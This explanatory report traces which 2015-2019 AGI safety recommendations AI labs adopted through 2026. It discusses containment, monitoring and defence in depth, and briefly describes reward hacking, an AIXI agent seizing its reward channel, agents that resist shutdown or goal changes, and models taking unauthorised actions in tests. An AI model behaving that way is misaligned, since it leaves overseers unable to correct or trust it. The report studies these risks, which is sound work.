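# Which early AGI safety recommendations AI labs adopted, 2015 to 2026

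## The recommendations of 2015 to 2019 and who made them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In 2015 nobody had built one, and most AI researchers thought it was decades away. Between 2015 and 2019 a small group of researchers wrote papers advising its future developers. Six recommendations recur in these papers: assume the design is flawed, put risky work before a review board, limit the system's contact with the outside world, develop tools for seeing what it computes, make it accept correction and shutdown, and share safety methods with other developers. Since then a few companies, known as labs, have built AI models far more general than any from that period. They also publish a good deal about how they work, so outsiders can compare their practices with the recommendations.

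### A small field and a few labs

AGI was still theoretical for the people who made these recommendations. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Every system of the day scored poorly by that standard because each could do little beyond one kind of task, such as playing Atari games, playing board games or steering a car. The definition also explains why these researchers were worried, because if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will usually get its way.

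Researchers disagreed widely about how long AI developers had to prepare. Everitt and his co-authors cite a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015. The researchers' median estimate for AI that does every task better than human workers was 2061, and individual answers ranged from a few years to never. AI Impacts reports that nearly half of the researchers in the same survey wanted more safety work than existed, while 11 percent thought the field already gave it too much priority.

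Few people worked on AGI safety full time. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the field to two institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their work before 2014 was largely theoretical. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the field attention and money, around the time deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was giving researchers real systems to experiment on.

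The labs were young as well. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, and also had its own research group, Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, too late for the advice to be addressed to them. Advisers and labs had close ties from the start. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the literature review, as on leave at DeepMind, and describes DeepMind and OpenAI as collaborators on AGI safety research.

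### Why the advice assumed reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most promising route to AGI. It also matched older theory. Burden recounts that researchers in the 2000s modelled advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and concluded that almost any goal gives such an agent reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to its goals.

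Small examples of the trouble already existed. OpenAI researchers had trained an agent to race a boat in a video game, but a slight error in the reward led it to drive in circles and crash into obstacles. Everitt and colleagues also cite the finding that a standard game-playing agent makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff, which are harmless only because they happen in a game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments from DeepMind, turned several such problems into experiments. Two standard algorithms learned to maximise the reward they could see and failed the tests in which the designers wanted something else, as expected, because neither had any mechanism for dealing with the difference.

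Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute disputed the picture of AGI as an agent. He held that a growing collection of specialised AI tools could reach superhuman ability without any agent among them. Bostrom replied, in effect, that the incentive to turn tools into agents would be too strong. The labs went on to build general systems in a way that neither side had discussed at length. They started with language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, and added reinforcement learning afterwards. Comparisons between the advice and later practice have to allow for this difference in how the systems were built.

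### The main texts

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) collected the proposals made up to that point and sorted them by whether the safeguard lies in society, in external constraints on the AI, or in the AI's own design. For the medium term, they favoured regulation, confinement, "oracle" systems that only answer questions, built-in motivational weaknesses, and merging people with machines. For the long term, they favoured systems that learn human values and systems with a human-like architecture. Several of these are not among the six recommendations, which are the ones from a much longer list that bear most directly on how a developer works.

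A year later came a paper of a different kind. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and addressed ordinary machine learning researchers. They thought that talk of superintelligence tended to be speculative and imprecise, and that one could discuss accidents perfectly well without it. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

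- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
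- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper's treatment of side effects shows how technical it is. One obvious remedy is to subtract from the agent's reward a distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the world *sᵢ* and the initial state *s₀*, but the agent will then also resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including those that people make. A better version compares the future under the agent's actual behaviour with the future in which it had done nothing. This requires a definition of doing nothing, and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause harm. Amodei and colleagues examine several ideas in this way and find a flaw in each. They were setting research problems and said little about how a lab should run itself.

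The Asilomar Principles are 23 short statements about AI research, ethics and long-term risk. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, convened at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. One principle is that development teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another is that systems that improve themselves should be under strict control. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, thought that the principles could become a foundation for self-policing among AI researchers, and even for international law. The principles are statements of intent with no means of enforcement.

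In their 2018 literature review, Everitt, Lea and Hutter compared the research agendas of MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute. They found that the agendas shared the same clusters of problems, which were how to specify the right goals, keep an agent reliable, ensure it lets people correct it, secure it against attack, let it learn without disasters, and understand its decisions. They also wrote that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist. Any near-term safeguards would therefore have to come from the developers.

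### The six recommendations in plain words

A safety mindset is the habit of assuming that a design is flawed and looking for how it fails. Its best-known statement is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on what he called the security mindset. Everitt and colleagues summarize it as guarding against whatever is not guaranteed to go right, as well as what can clearly go wrong. They add that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of yet.

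Review boards examine research or a planned release for danger and can restrict or stop it. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed them in 2013, slightly before the other recommendations. The proposal reached the later literature partly through *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), in which Baum called for such measures in AGI research at universities. By Fitzgerald and colleagues' count, however, the number of academic AGI projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, while the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39.

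Boxing, often called containment or confinement, means limiting an AI system's contact with the outside world, for instance by cutting its network access or only letting it answer questions. The containment guidelines that James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy published in 2017 are the main text on the subject.

Transparency tools are methods for finding out what a model computes internally, and are unrelated to a company's openness about its business. The recommendation to develop them came more from a research programme than from a manifesto. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues showed how to produce pictures of the features that parts of an image-recognition network respond to. The literature review lists such work under "intelligibility", which is now usually called interpretability.

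Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its developers. Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, named the problem in a 2015 paper. They recommended research on it because nobody knew how to build a corrigible agent.

Under the advice to share safety tools, developers would pass on whatever makes AI safer, even to competitors. Turchin and colleagues give two versions of this advice, which are to spread the theory of AI safety among all the main players so that every AI creator uses it, or to sell safety tools as a service. A companion recommendation is to limit publication of whatever makes AI more capable.

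### What the authors disagreed about

No single document of the period lists all six. The 2018 review comes closest, with short passages on the security mindset, boxing, intelligibility and corrigibility. Its policy section discusses regulation and information sharing but not review boards. The people making the recommendations also had no common programme. For example, someone could accept all of *Concrete Problems* and still reject the scenarios that led MIRI to study corrigibility.

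They disagreed about individual recommendations too. Yudkowsky and others doubted that any box would hold a highly intelligent AGI, and Everitt and colleagues recommended boxing only as a possible constraint on more limited systems. One line of research on corrigibility produced agents that defer to a human because they are unsure what the human wants, but that may ignore a shutdown command when the human seems likely to be mistaken. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a merit or a defect. In a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sharing information between rival AGI teams made a dangerous race worse, which is one reason to separate sharing safety methods from sharing everything else.

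Authors also disagreed about whether outsiders should make any of this compulsory. Some called for a global regulator, while others feared that regulation would deprive society of the benefits of AI. In a separate 2017 article, Baum expected researchers to look for ways around rules imposed from outside. He put more trust in measures that make them want to build safe systems: social norms among colleagues, pressure from customers such as car makers who need safe AI, and public commitments that are awkward to break.

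### Local and global measures

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green divide safety measures into local ones, which make one particular AI safe, and global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They sort the proposed global measures into four groups: preventing AGI altogether, letting the first superintelligent AI stop all others, having many AIs keep one another in check, and making people part of the AI. Most earlier proposals, including most of those in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, are local by this definition.

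A lab can follow five of the six recommendations without anyone else's permission: cultivating a safety mindset, setting up a review board, boxing its models, developing transparency tools and studying corrigibility. It is reasonable to hold individual labs to these five because none requires rivals or governments to act first. The exception is sharing safety tools, which is meant to affect systems that others build. Turchin and colleagues list it among the ways to make it more likely that the first powerful AI is safe.

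A lab could follow all five local recommendations perfectly while a less careful developer elsewhere builds the dangerous system. Turchin and colleagues mention two ways a local measure could come to protect everyone, through an international agreement or through a first AI so dominant that only its own safety matters. Labs can hardly count on the second, so without an agreement, one lab's good practice protects the world only to the extent that other labs copy it.

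### How much attention developers paid to safety in 2017

Baum's survey, which gives a baseline, was the first attempt to find every active AGI project and record, among other things, its attitude to safety. It identified 45 projects, most of them at universities or companies. The academic projects tended to describe their goal as advancing knowledge, while the corporate ones tended to say that they wanted to benefit humanity and were more likely to work on safety.

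The 2020 follow-up applied one set of definitions to both years. A project counts as active if it has dedicated efforts on AGI safety, moderate if it acknowledges the issue but has no such efforts, and dismissive if it argues that the concern is mistaken. Projects that could not be judged from public sources are listed as "unspecified". The follow-up also added projects that the first search had missed, which brought the total for 2017 to at least 70.

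| Attitude to AGI safety in 2017 | Baum's original 45 projects | Enlarged list of 70 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 |

On both lists, more than half of the projects had said nothing that the researchers could classify, and fewer than three in ten had anyone working on the problem. Open hostility was rare. But these counts give a tiny project the same weight as DeepMind, and 28 of the 70 projects were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer. DeepMind and OpenAI, which both did safety research, were two of the four large projects. The other two were academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. Fitzgerald and colleagues read the figures as a sign of widespread neglect, but cautioned that their method may overstate it because a project can work on safety without announcing it.

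## How to judge whether a lab adopted a recommendation

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's safety work comes from the lab itself. A lab may do more than it announces, as Fitzgerald and colleagues cautioned, or announce a practice and follow it loosely or not at all. Comparisons of labs' practices with the advice of 2015 to 2019 must therefore apply the same procedure to every lab and record how good the evidence is.

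### Four steps to a verdict

1. State the recommendation's purpose and its means. The purpose of boxing, for instance, is to keep an AI system from doing harm outside, and the means is to limit its contact with the world.
2. Find the lab's documents. These include safety policies, research papers, answers to surveys, and system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model.
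3. Grade the evidence in those documents.
4. Give a dated verdict of adopted, reinterpreted or ignored.

The evidence comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- Stated intention: the lab says that it will do something, or that it favours doing it.
- Written policy: the lab has published a rule for who must do what, and when. Frontier safety policies, which tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities that a model reaches, belong here.
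- Described operation: the lab reports what it did in a particular case, such as the tests it ran on one model.
- Outside check: someone independent of the lab confirms the practice.

A lab has adopted a recommendation if it documents a practice that serves the same purpose by the recommended means. A promise alone does not count as adoption. The lab has reinterpreted the recommendation if it keeps the name or the purpose but changes the means, what the recommendation applies to, or how strict it is. It has ignored the recommendation if it documents no such practice, or documents the opposite. "Ignored" describes the record and does not imply that anyone at the lab read the advice and rejected it.

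Verdicts need dates because labs change course. If a lab took up a practice and later gave it up, the verdict is "adopted, then dropped". For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Anthropic had promised to pause and now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do.

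Other practices lapse without announcement. In a human uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when an AI model helps them. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. As of June 2026, OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since the GPT-5 system card.

### A worked example: outside testing before release

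In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to draw on independent experts for red-teaming at every major public release of a more powerful model. Red-teaming means probing a model to find out how it could do harm.

Letting qualified outsiders test a model before its public release is meant to catch dangers that the lab's own staff overlook or have reasons to play down. For OpenAI, the relevant documents are the system card for GPT-5.5, its flagship model in spring 2026, and the company's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which summarises both documents.

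The 2023 pledge alone is a stated intention, but the later documents support a higher grade, described operation. OpenAI named its testers, including Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biological risks, Irregular for cybersecurity, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. Some worked with a version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The evidence still falls short of a full outside check. Some testers have published their own accounts of pre-release work, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from that period, and OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards.

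The verdict as of 3 June 2026 is that OpenAI had adopted outside testing before public release, but this depends on how one states the recommendation's purpose. OpenAI told the institute that the outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The pledge covers public releases, so OpenAI kept it. If the recommendation had been to test a model before anyone relies on it, the verdict would be "reinterpreted". Meta, by contrast, reported that outside tests of its model Muse Spark were complete before broad internal use.

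A verdict of "ignored" can rest on very different evidence. xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testing before release, while the Chinese company Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none. Both companies get the same verdict, but a new document could change xAI's.

### Three traps

A lab may have its own reasons for doing what was recommended. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that all 16 companies that made the commitments had reported their models' capabilities. Any company with a product to sell would do so anyway. A lab that guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also protects its trade secrets as well as the public. "Adopted" therefore means only that a lab's practice matches the advice, whatever the cause.

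Public documents can also make a lab seem to have done more or less than it has. Meta held that it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit, because they took the promise to mean sharing more than what is public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covers its AI systems. Labs also have good reason not to describe fully how they protect their models' weights, since that would help thieves, and sometimes they do not mention other things they do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues could find no public statement that Anthropic monitored its deployed models, but they strongly suspected that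 it did.

The third trap is dating a recommendation from when it was written instead of when it was published. If a researcher showed a memo to ten colleagues in 2018 and put it online in 2023, the memo is good evidence of what the researcher thought in 2018. But it cannot have influenced most people at the labs before 2023, even if their practice closely resembled it. The ten colleagues are an exception, and in such a small field some of them may have worked at a lab.

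### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of whether AI companies had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

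The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The table gives the average for each commitment and the scores of five large developers, in percent.

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
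| Watermarking and provenance | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 64 | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 71 |
| Research on societal risks | 55 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Information sharing | 53 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Red-teaming | 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35 | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
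| Security of model weights | 23 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on security of model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, because Palantir has zero in one count and full marks in the other. Scores on some individual indicators were even lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Half of the 16 companies showed that outsiders had red-teamed their models.

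The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. But the first group consists of Inflection, which scored 37 percent, and the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association. We therefore learn little from a company's early signing that we couldn't learn from its Forum membership.

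Scores under the rubric can overstate or understate what a company did. Most companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models to watermark. Meta got a point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. A zero may mean only that the researchers found no document. The commitments overlap only partly with the early advice. Red-teaming is close to the advice to adopt a safety mindset, and information sharing is close to the advice to share safety tools, but no indicator covers boxing, interpretability or corrigibility.

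### Two regular indexes

The AI Safety Index is more recent and broader. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0). OpenAI was second with 2.28 (listed as a C in the index's table but a C+ in one passage), followed by Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

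The evidence behind the index's grades is more useful for judging adoption than the grades themselves. The index compares the companies' practices, and most of its indicators carry over from one edition to the next, so readers can track changes. The institute found no case among the nine companies' flagship models in which independent experts had reviewed the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

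An overall grade cannot show whether a lab adopted a specific recommendation, because it averages judgements on matters as different as benchmark scores, military contracts and whistleblower protection. Each expert also decides how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that its method may undervalue safety culture. The second limitation matters when judging whether a lab adopted the safety mindset, which is largely cultural.

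The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models and business. This kind of transparency is unrelated to transparency tools. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year and Meta lost 29, but Anthropic lost only 5 and Google 6.

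Part of the fall may come from changes to the measure. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators and made several others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The index can show whether a lab discloses something to the public. For example, a company can earn a point for disclosing which outsiders evaluated its model before release, whatever they found. Scores also depend on who prepares the report, since companies that prepare their own do considerably better. The researchers had to compile the reports for six companies, including Anthropic. The results are also ageing, because the models assessed include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment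 of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

### What experts still urged in 2023

Advice can also go out of date, and a lab that drops a practice nobody recommends any more has not obviously done wrong. A survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, shows how much of the early advice still had support in 2023. In April and May of that year, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Of the 51 who replied, an average of 85 percent agreed with each statement.

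None of the statements repeats the early advice exactly. The table pairs each recommendation with the nearest one.

| Early recommendation | Nearest statement: AGI labs should ... | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mindset | commission external red teams before deploying powerful models | 98.0% |
| Review boards | review research internally for potential harms before publishing it | 98.0% |
| Boxing | contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 80.4% |
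| Transparency tools | (no matching statement) | – |
| Corrigibility research | implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques | 96.1% |
| Sharing safety tools | share threat intelligence and information on security incidents | 92.1% |
| Withholding capabilities research | not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 84.3% |

Boxing is the only close match, since the matching statement gives boxing and air-gapping (keeping a computer off all networks) as examples. That statement had solid support, though less than average. An internal check before publication does not require a standing board that can stop a project, and "alignment techniques" covers far more than corrigibility. 96.1 percent also wanted labs to have an emergency plan, which might include switching systems off, but such a plan concerns the lab's readiness to act, not whether the AI would resist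 being switched off.

Respondents could also suggest practices missing from the list. Two asked for internal review boards and one for mandatory interpretability standards, so both ideas still had some support, but the survey didn't measure how widely experts shared them. Support was much weaker for involving rival labs before a release. Fifty-nine percent wanted researchers from other labs to examine powerful models before deployment, and 42 percent thought labs should notify one another before deploying them.

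High agreement was easy to reach in this survey. The statements were abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised agreement, and respondents didn't have to say how strict a practice should be or when it should start. Also, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs, and some statements described what labs were already doing or planning.

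## Safety mindset inside the labs

The safety mindset is the hardest of the six recommendations to check from outside, because it concerns how people think. But Yudkowsky described it in enough detail that outsiders can look for signs of it in what the labs publish, who has authority over technical decisions, and how much computing power goes to safety.

### The habits that make up the mindset

The fullest description of this mindset is *AI safety mindset*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He took the idea from computer security, particularly from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. One of Schneier's examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

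With AI, the same habit means looking for strange ways a system could meet its goal. Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote the 2018 literature review. AIXI takes whatever actions maximise a number that arrives through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that people would control this channel and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the channel and preventing anyone from taking it back. AIXI would then be working as designed, since reward is the only thing it pursues. Hutter had written out the whole design in mathematics, so nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

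Yudkowsky also wants researchers to presume that their next scheme will fail. A security design has to survive every attack an opponent can find, and surviving every attack so far does not prove that it will survive the next one. He thinks AI developers face a similar problem because a powerful optimiser searches through its options much as an attacker would. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that it would achieve far more compression by building devices that transmit long encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key, which would let it compress the data to almost nothing.

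People are reluctant to search hard for flaws in their own ideas, so outside experts should examine every safety scheme. In MIRI's version of this, new researchers wrote a short program meant to either do something useful or destroy the world if run on a computer with unlimited processing power, and senior colleagues then argued about what it would really do.

Researchers should also prefer designs simple enough to reason about, because extra parts can weaken a system. For example, the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector, which scrambled each letter more times but also guaranteed that no letter was ever encrypted as itself, a flaw that codebreakers found extremely useful.

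Finally, exotic failures count as serious bugs. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets line up, NASA's engineers fix it even though they don't expect that alignment during the mission, because the crash is evidence that the software does not work as they thought.

Yudkowsky also advises developers to avoid having a superhuman opponent in the first place, a rule with no close equivalent in computer security. Isolating the AI may be a sensible backup, but the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. He suggests asking whether the AI would do harm if it were omniscient and omnipotent. If it would, its developers have built the wrong AI, however weak it is now.

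### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Many careful programmers imagine attacks and block them one by one. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia" and considers it the easier half of the security mindset. The harder half, "deep security", is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

His standard example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. But an attacker who can read the file can probably read the key too, and hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps. A deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. The system then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

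The dialogue uses arithmetic to show why ordinary testing is not enough. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.

Yudkowsky suggests an exercise for learning deep security, though he doubts that it will work. The developer writes down the story of why the system is safe, then keeps rewriting it until it contains only neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" is a hope, which the developer might replace with "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries." Fifty bits correspond to about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion tries give an attacker roughly one chance in a thousand. The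 limit on tries must itself be justified by facts that a developer can check separately: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow about 800 billion tries.

The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, came out a day later and deals with organisations. In it, a company wants to build trading drones and think about security once it has a prototype. Yudkowsky's security professional replies that nobody can add security afterwards, and that an adviser who has to win an argument over every precaution will fail. The project needs someone with the full security mindset and at least the status of a cofounder. It should expect to take two years longer than a careless rival, or 50 percent longer if that is less, and that estimate is optimistic.

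One reader, who had worked in fraud prevention, objected that most companies are right to ignore such advice because stopping all fraud would cost them more than they lose to it each year. Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning for software that destroys nothing important when it fails. So the disagreement is about whether developers could absorb and repair a failure of advanced AI.

### The 2017 scale

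In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) turned the mindset into something like a grading scale. He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, but MIRI did not publish it until 30 May 2022. Until then, most people at the labs had to rely on his published essays and a 2017 strategy summary in which MIRI listed similar conditions and said that no project met all of them.

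The six dimensions are trustworthy command, closure (the ability to keep capability-relevant findings from spreading), security against theft, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset, and resources. Yudkowsky describes three levels of alignment mindset:

| Level | What the project looks like |
|---|---|
| Token | Some leaders "sort of vaguely understand" that AIs do not automatically do what the boss wants. They have hired people who are "at least pretending to work on that in a technical way". |
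| Improving | The safety group's technical work is "neither obvious nor wrong". Leaders have "ordinary paranoia about AIs" and expect alignment to take some extra effort. |
| Adequate | The project has realised that "building an AGI is mostly about aligning it". Its technical lead has the full security mindset and "effectively unlimited political capital". Staff have written down their assumptions as neutral facts and monitor whether they are true. |

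In 2017, Yudkowsky thought that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was "out of the basement" on safety mindset. He rated OpenAI's safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, but as far as he knew, it still didn't apply to serious AGI.

### What labs publish about their own failures

Labs now look for failures in their models and publish many of them, including cases in which models took harmful or unauthorised actions on real systems during tests. Some of this work resembles deep security. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the company's methods would detect them. This would test an assumption behind the safeguards instead of adding another safeguard.

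OpenAI's leaders have also become blunter. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He also argued that chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble) is failing, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment* (Park, 2026).

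Outside scrutiny has grown too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company in November 2026, under rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, and publication. This goes further than the short pre-release tests OpenAI had allowed until then. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promised to embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but so far this is a stated intention.

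The labs depart from Yudkowsky's advice when they find a failure. He would take an odd failure as proof that the design is wrong. Park writes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its system card reported a drop in how well people can monitor the model. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These employees at least seem to have the paranoia Yudkowsky asked for, whether or not they can act on it.

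### Written safety arguments

The most common safety document at the labs is the frontier safety policy. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies formalize ordinary paranoia, since the company has to imagine dangerous capabilities in advance and decide how to respond. But a policy can specify which safeguards to use without giving an argument that they will work.

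OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a strategy of "defense in depth". During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

Yudkowsky wanted one main defence that works by itself, with a simple explanation of why it works, though he had no objection to backups. He worried about relying on a series of weaker safeguards because a single trick may get past all of them. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand gets through when the misses are independent, but one in ten gets through when whatever fools one safeguard also fools the other two. OpenAI could answer that nobody has found the equivalent of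 password hashing for alignment, and that weaker safeguards are better than nothing while researchers look for it.

Some current practice is closer to the 2017 exercise. Anthropic now measures how well it can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems, and has published a snapshot of the results. Any argument that these agents are safe to use inside the company depends partly on this ability, so measuring it helps monitor whether an assumption behind the argument still holds.

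### The Superalignment team

OpenAI came close to giving safety the kind of authority that Yudkowsky recommended when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

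The pledge covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 percent of it. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), OpenAI also did not tell the team how to spread the compute over the four years. The team might have got 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

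Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more between budgets. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

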